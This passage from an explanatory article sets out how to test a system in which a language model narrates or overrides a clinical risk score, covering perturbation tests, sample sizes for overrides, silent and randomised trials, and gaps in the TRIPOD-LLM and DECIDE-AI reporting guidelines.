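**Agreement of reasons.** The tester compares each narration with the SHAP values. For each override, the tester deletes the stated reason from the notes and runs the case again to see whether the model still overrides the score.

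A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so the tester runs each case several times and counts the patients whose estimated risk is above a treatment threshold in some runs and below it in others. Bean and colleagues ran each model 60 times on every scenario. Averaging the runs before calculating the Brier score would make the system look more accurate than it is in practice, because averaging cancels out most of the random variation, but a doctor normally sees a single answer. Repeated runs also don't add patients, so running 300 overrides ten times still gives the outcomes of only 300 people.

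### Changing one thing at a time

Past cases show how the system handles ordinary records. Changing those records on purpose shows what the language model responds to.

| Change to Ruth's case | Response to look for |
|---|---|
| Score set to 2%, 5%, 9%, 20% or 40%, same notes | The reported number follows the score, or the system questions it for a stated reason |
| Same score, notes reworded or put in a different order | No change |
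| Same score, with a line saying that she likes chocolate | No change |
| Same score, with a letter about a heart attack in May | The system withdraws the score |
| Score missing | The system reports that it has no score |
| Score of 9 instead of 0.09 | The system rejects it or asks for a check |
| Another patient's score, or Ruth's from six years ago | The system notices the wrong name or date |

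To measure how closely the language model follows the score, the tester can vary the score and plot the number the model reports against the one it was given. A slope of 1 means the model copies the score, and a slope of 0 means it ignores the score. The average slope in Zeng and Zhang's ventilator experiment was about a third. A slope near 1 isn't enough to pass the test, because a model that copied corrupted scores would also have one.

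Rewording a message can change the advice a language model gives. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

One test is to give the language model a corrupted score that looks plausible, such as 6% instead of 9%. The model may be unable to catch the error. If it misses it, that is a reason to have ordinary code recalculate the score from its recorded inputs rather than to add stricter instructions to the prompt.

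The effects of changing the score and changing the notes can also interact. A language model might follow a low score when the notes are unremarkable but override it when they mention chest pain. Testing five scores with four versions of the notes for 200 patients, three times each, takes 12,000 runs, which a computer can do overnight. These tests measure the model's behaviour but not its accuracy, because once the tester has added a heart attack to a patient's notes, the patient's real outcome can't be used to check the model's prediction.

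### How many overrides are enough?

Suppose a language model overrides 3% of 10,000 cases. That leaves 300 overrides to study, and if 10% of those patients have the event, the estimate rests on 30 people. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.034

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%. If the language model had lowered all 300 scores from 9% to 6%, the break-even rate of 7.5% would fall inside that range, so ten thousand cases couldn't settle whether the change helped.

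| Margin of error wanted | Overrides needed | Cases needed if 3% are overridden |
|---|---|---|
| ±3.4 points | 300 | 10,000 |
| ±2 points | about 860 | about 29,000 |
| ±1 point | about 3,460 | about 115,000 |

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) suggested that a validation study include at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. At these rates, observing 100 events among the overridden patients would require about 33,000 cases. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley and colleagues advise against such rules of thumb and recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting.

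The number of patients needed also depends on the measure. For one model of worsening illness, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that 347 patients are enough to estimate the ranking measure with the chosen precision, but that the calibration slope requires 949, including 408 with the event. A tester with 300 overrides should probably report the average prediction and the observed rate rather than estimate the slope.

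Small groups also make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of risk estimates by language models, checks for this by simulating outcomes for a perfectly calibrated forecaster 10,000 times and counting how often chance alone produces a calibration error as large as the observed one. With 300 overrides in ten bands of 30, and risks near 10%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average error of about 4 percentage points.

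A hospital group could collect enough overrides by having the language model read 100,000 old records whose outcomes are already known. A single clinic would have to pool its results with those of other clinics, which works only if they all use the same models and prompt.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) argues that a decision-maker should choose the option with the higher expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate, so a clinic need not wait for a precise answer. That is reasonable when the clinic must choose now. But when the choice is whether to let a language model override a risk score, the clinic can usually keep using the score and collect more cases while the model runs with its output hidden.

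### Running the system silently

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. COMPOSER-LLM went through one before its launch. A test on old records can't fully replace this trial, because live notes arrive late and incomplete.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a conventional model at a children's hospital. The model predicted each patient's length of stay on admission, and the researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. The trial covered 1,052 admissions in six months. If a language model had overridden 3% of those predictions, there would have been about 32 overrides, far too few to judge their accuracy.

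A silent trial of that size is better suited to finding practical faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking calibration and looking for missing data, delays and patients the model wasn't built for. For a combined system, the hospital should also compare the live override rate with the rate on old records. If the rate jumped from 3% to 8%, the hospital would need to explain why before anyone saw the output.

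Hospitals have no agreed method for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against clinicians' findings about the patients, and some checked more thoroughly than others.

Ruth's clinic can't run a silent trial for ten years. *AI as an intervention* suggests using an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For example, a cardiologist could review each override within a week. That would catch a misread letter, but it wouldn't show whether 6% was a better estimate than 9%.

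### Randomised comparisons with users

Nobody reads the narration in a silent trial, so measuring its effect on decisions requires an experiment with users. One group could see the score and its threshold, a second could see the same score with an explanation written by code, and a third could see it with the language model's narration. A fourth group could see the score after the language model has overridden it. Comparing the narration group with a group that sees no score would be less useful, because any benefit might come from the score rather than the narration.

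An early test can use invented cases, so researchers can include wrong scores without endangering anyone. They should report decisions separately for right and wrong scores, as the dermatology experiments did for right and wrong advice. The participants must be real doctors or patients, because simulated patients poorly predicted how real ones behaved.

If a live trial randomises individual patients, a doctor who reads the narration for one patient may remember its reasoning when treating another in the comparison group. Randomising doctors instead avoids this but makes the results less precise, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Suppose 20 doctors each see 50 patients, and the correlation between decisions by the same doctor is 0.05. The 1,000 patients then provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or 290, independent patients.

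To test overrides, researchers can wait until the language model proposes one and then decide at random whether to apply it. This is efficient because patients whose scores the model leaves unchanged provide no information about the effect of overrides. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the event rate from 10% to 7%, each group would still need about 1,350 patients. If the model proposes overrides in 3% of cases, filling both groups would take about 90,000 cases.

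Trials of medical AI are rare even for simpler products. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

### When treatment changes the outcome

After launch, the system influences the outcomes used to check it. Suppose the language model correctly raises the estimated readmission risk of 300 patients from 10% to 30%, and the hospital responds with home visits that prevent a third of their readmissions. The observed rate is then 20%, halfway between the two estimates, so the override appears to have left the Brier score unchanged. If the visits prevent half of the readmissions, the observed rate is 15%, and the override appears to have made the score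 worse even though it was accurate.

The same effect can make a bad override look good. Suppose doctors see Ruth's 9% score and prescribe tablets that cut her risk by a quarter, so 6.75% of people like her have events. A chatbot that lowers the score to 6% will seem more accurate than the equations. If the clinic then trusts the 6% and stops prescribing, the rate will return to 9%.

*TRIAGE* argues that silent running allows unbiased detection of calibration drift because hidden predictions don't influence care. That is true of the hidden predictions, but Ruth's doctor already sees the original score and treats patients because of it. A silent test of a chatbot's changes to that score would therefore still use outcomes distorted by that treatment, as would a test on old records from a clinic that used the score.

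Recording which patients received treatment helps, but comparing treated with untreated patients isn't enough, because doctors treat the patients they worry about most. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. A common method gives extra weight to patients whose actual treatment matched what the new rule would have chosen. This method fails when there are no such patients. For example, if every patient with a risk above 7.5% got tablets, the records contain no untreated patients with a risk of 9%.

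Randomisation avoids most of this difficulty because it compares patients' outcomes under each version, including the effects of any treatment that the version prompts. It shows whether the override helps patients, which is the more important question, but not whether 6% was the right number. Withholding some alerts at random could help to answer that, though it would be hard to justify for patients at high risk.

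### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of risk model, language model, prompt and connecting software that was tested. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the study in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Running a full trial for every update is impossible, but the automated tests are easy enough to repeat each time.

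The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose the old and new versions each override 300 of the same 10,000 cases, but only 150 cases are overridden by both. The rate is still 3%, yet half of the new version's overrides affect patients whose scores the old version did not override. The tester has to compare the versions case by case and recalculate the Brier difference for the cases that changed.

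Developers also need cases that they never use to adjust the prompt. If they keep rewording the prompt until the results improve on one set of cases, they may be fitting it to the quirks of those patients. The system needs retesting when the risk model is updated or the form for doctors' notes is redesigned, even if the language model stays the same. A silent trial makes sense when live inputs change, and a new experiment with users makes sense when an update substantially changes what they read.

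Some faults appear between planned updates, for instance when a supplier changes a hosted model. The override rate can give an early warning because staff can calculate it before outcomes are known. A hospital that scores 1,000 patients a month and expects 30 overrides would usually see about 19 to 41 by chance, so 45 would be worth investigating. Staff can then use the audit records to find out which cases changed. It is unclear how often organisations do anything like this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence about how they monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

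### What the reporting guidelines leave out

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include when they publish a study. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items for research on language models in healthcare. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which is for small, early studies in which an AI system influences real care. DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones.

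| Information about a combined system | TRIPOD-LLM | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt and how researchers developed it | Yes | Not specifically |
| Consistency of outputs | Yes | No |
| Changes to the system | Results after an update | Timing, reasons and effects |
| How often users depart from its advice | No | Yes, with reasons |
| Comparison with the score alone | Not specifically | Comparison groups optional |
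| Calibration of the final number | No | No |
| Separate results for overridden cases | No | Only if researchers choose them as a subgroup |
| Whether the stated reasons match the score | No | No |

These gaps come partly from what each guideline covers. DECIDE-AI treats the algorithm and its supporting software as one AI system, and covers disagreement between that system and its users. When a language model changes a risk model's score, the change happens inside that system, so a study could follow the checklist without reporting it. TRIPOD-LLM covers language models, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models. Researchers could follow both and still not report how the two models performed together.

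DECIDE-AI omits interpretability and trust because, according to Vasey and colleagues, there was no accepted way to measure either, and some experts doubted whether interpretability affects an output's clinical value. Omitting them was reasonable in 2022 for explanations in general, but checking whether a narration gives the right sign for each SHAP value is a narrower task, and researchers can now do it with known error rates.

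Vasey and colleagues provide a reporting checklist rather than a test protocol, and they warn that following it doesn't show that a study was well designed. They accept changes to a system during early evaluation if researchers make them safely and report them. In a comparative trial, however, changing the system midway can make the result impossible to interpret.

Researchers often don't report even what the existing checklists cover. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies. None published its prompts in full, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that details of models and prompts were often missing from the 23 studies it assessed. Without the prompt, another hospital can't rerun the system to see whether the results hold for its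 own patients.
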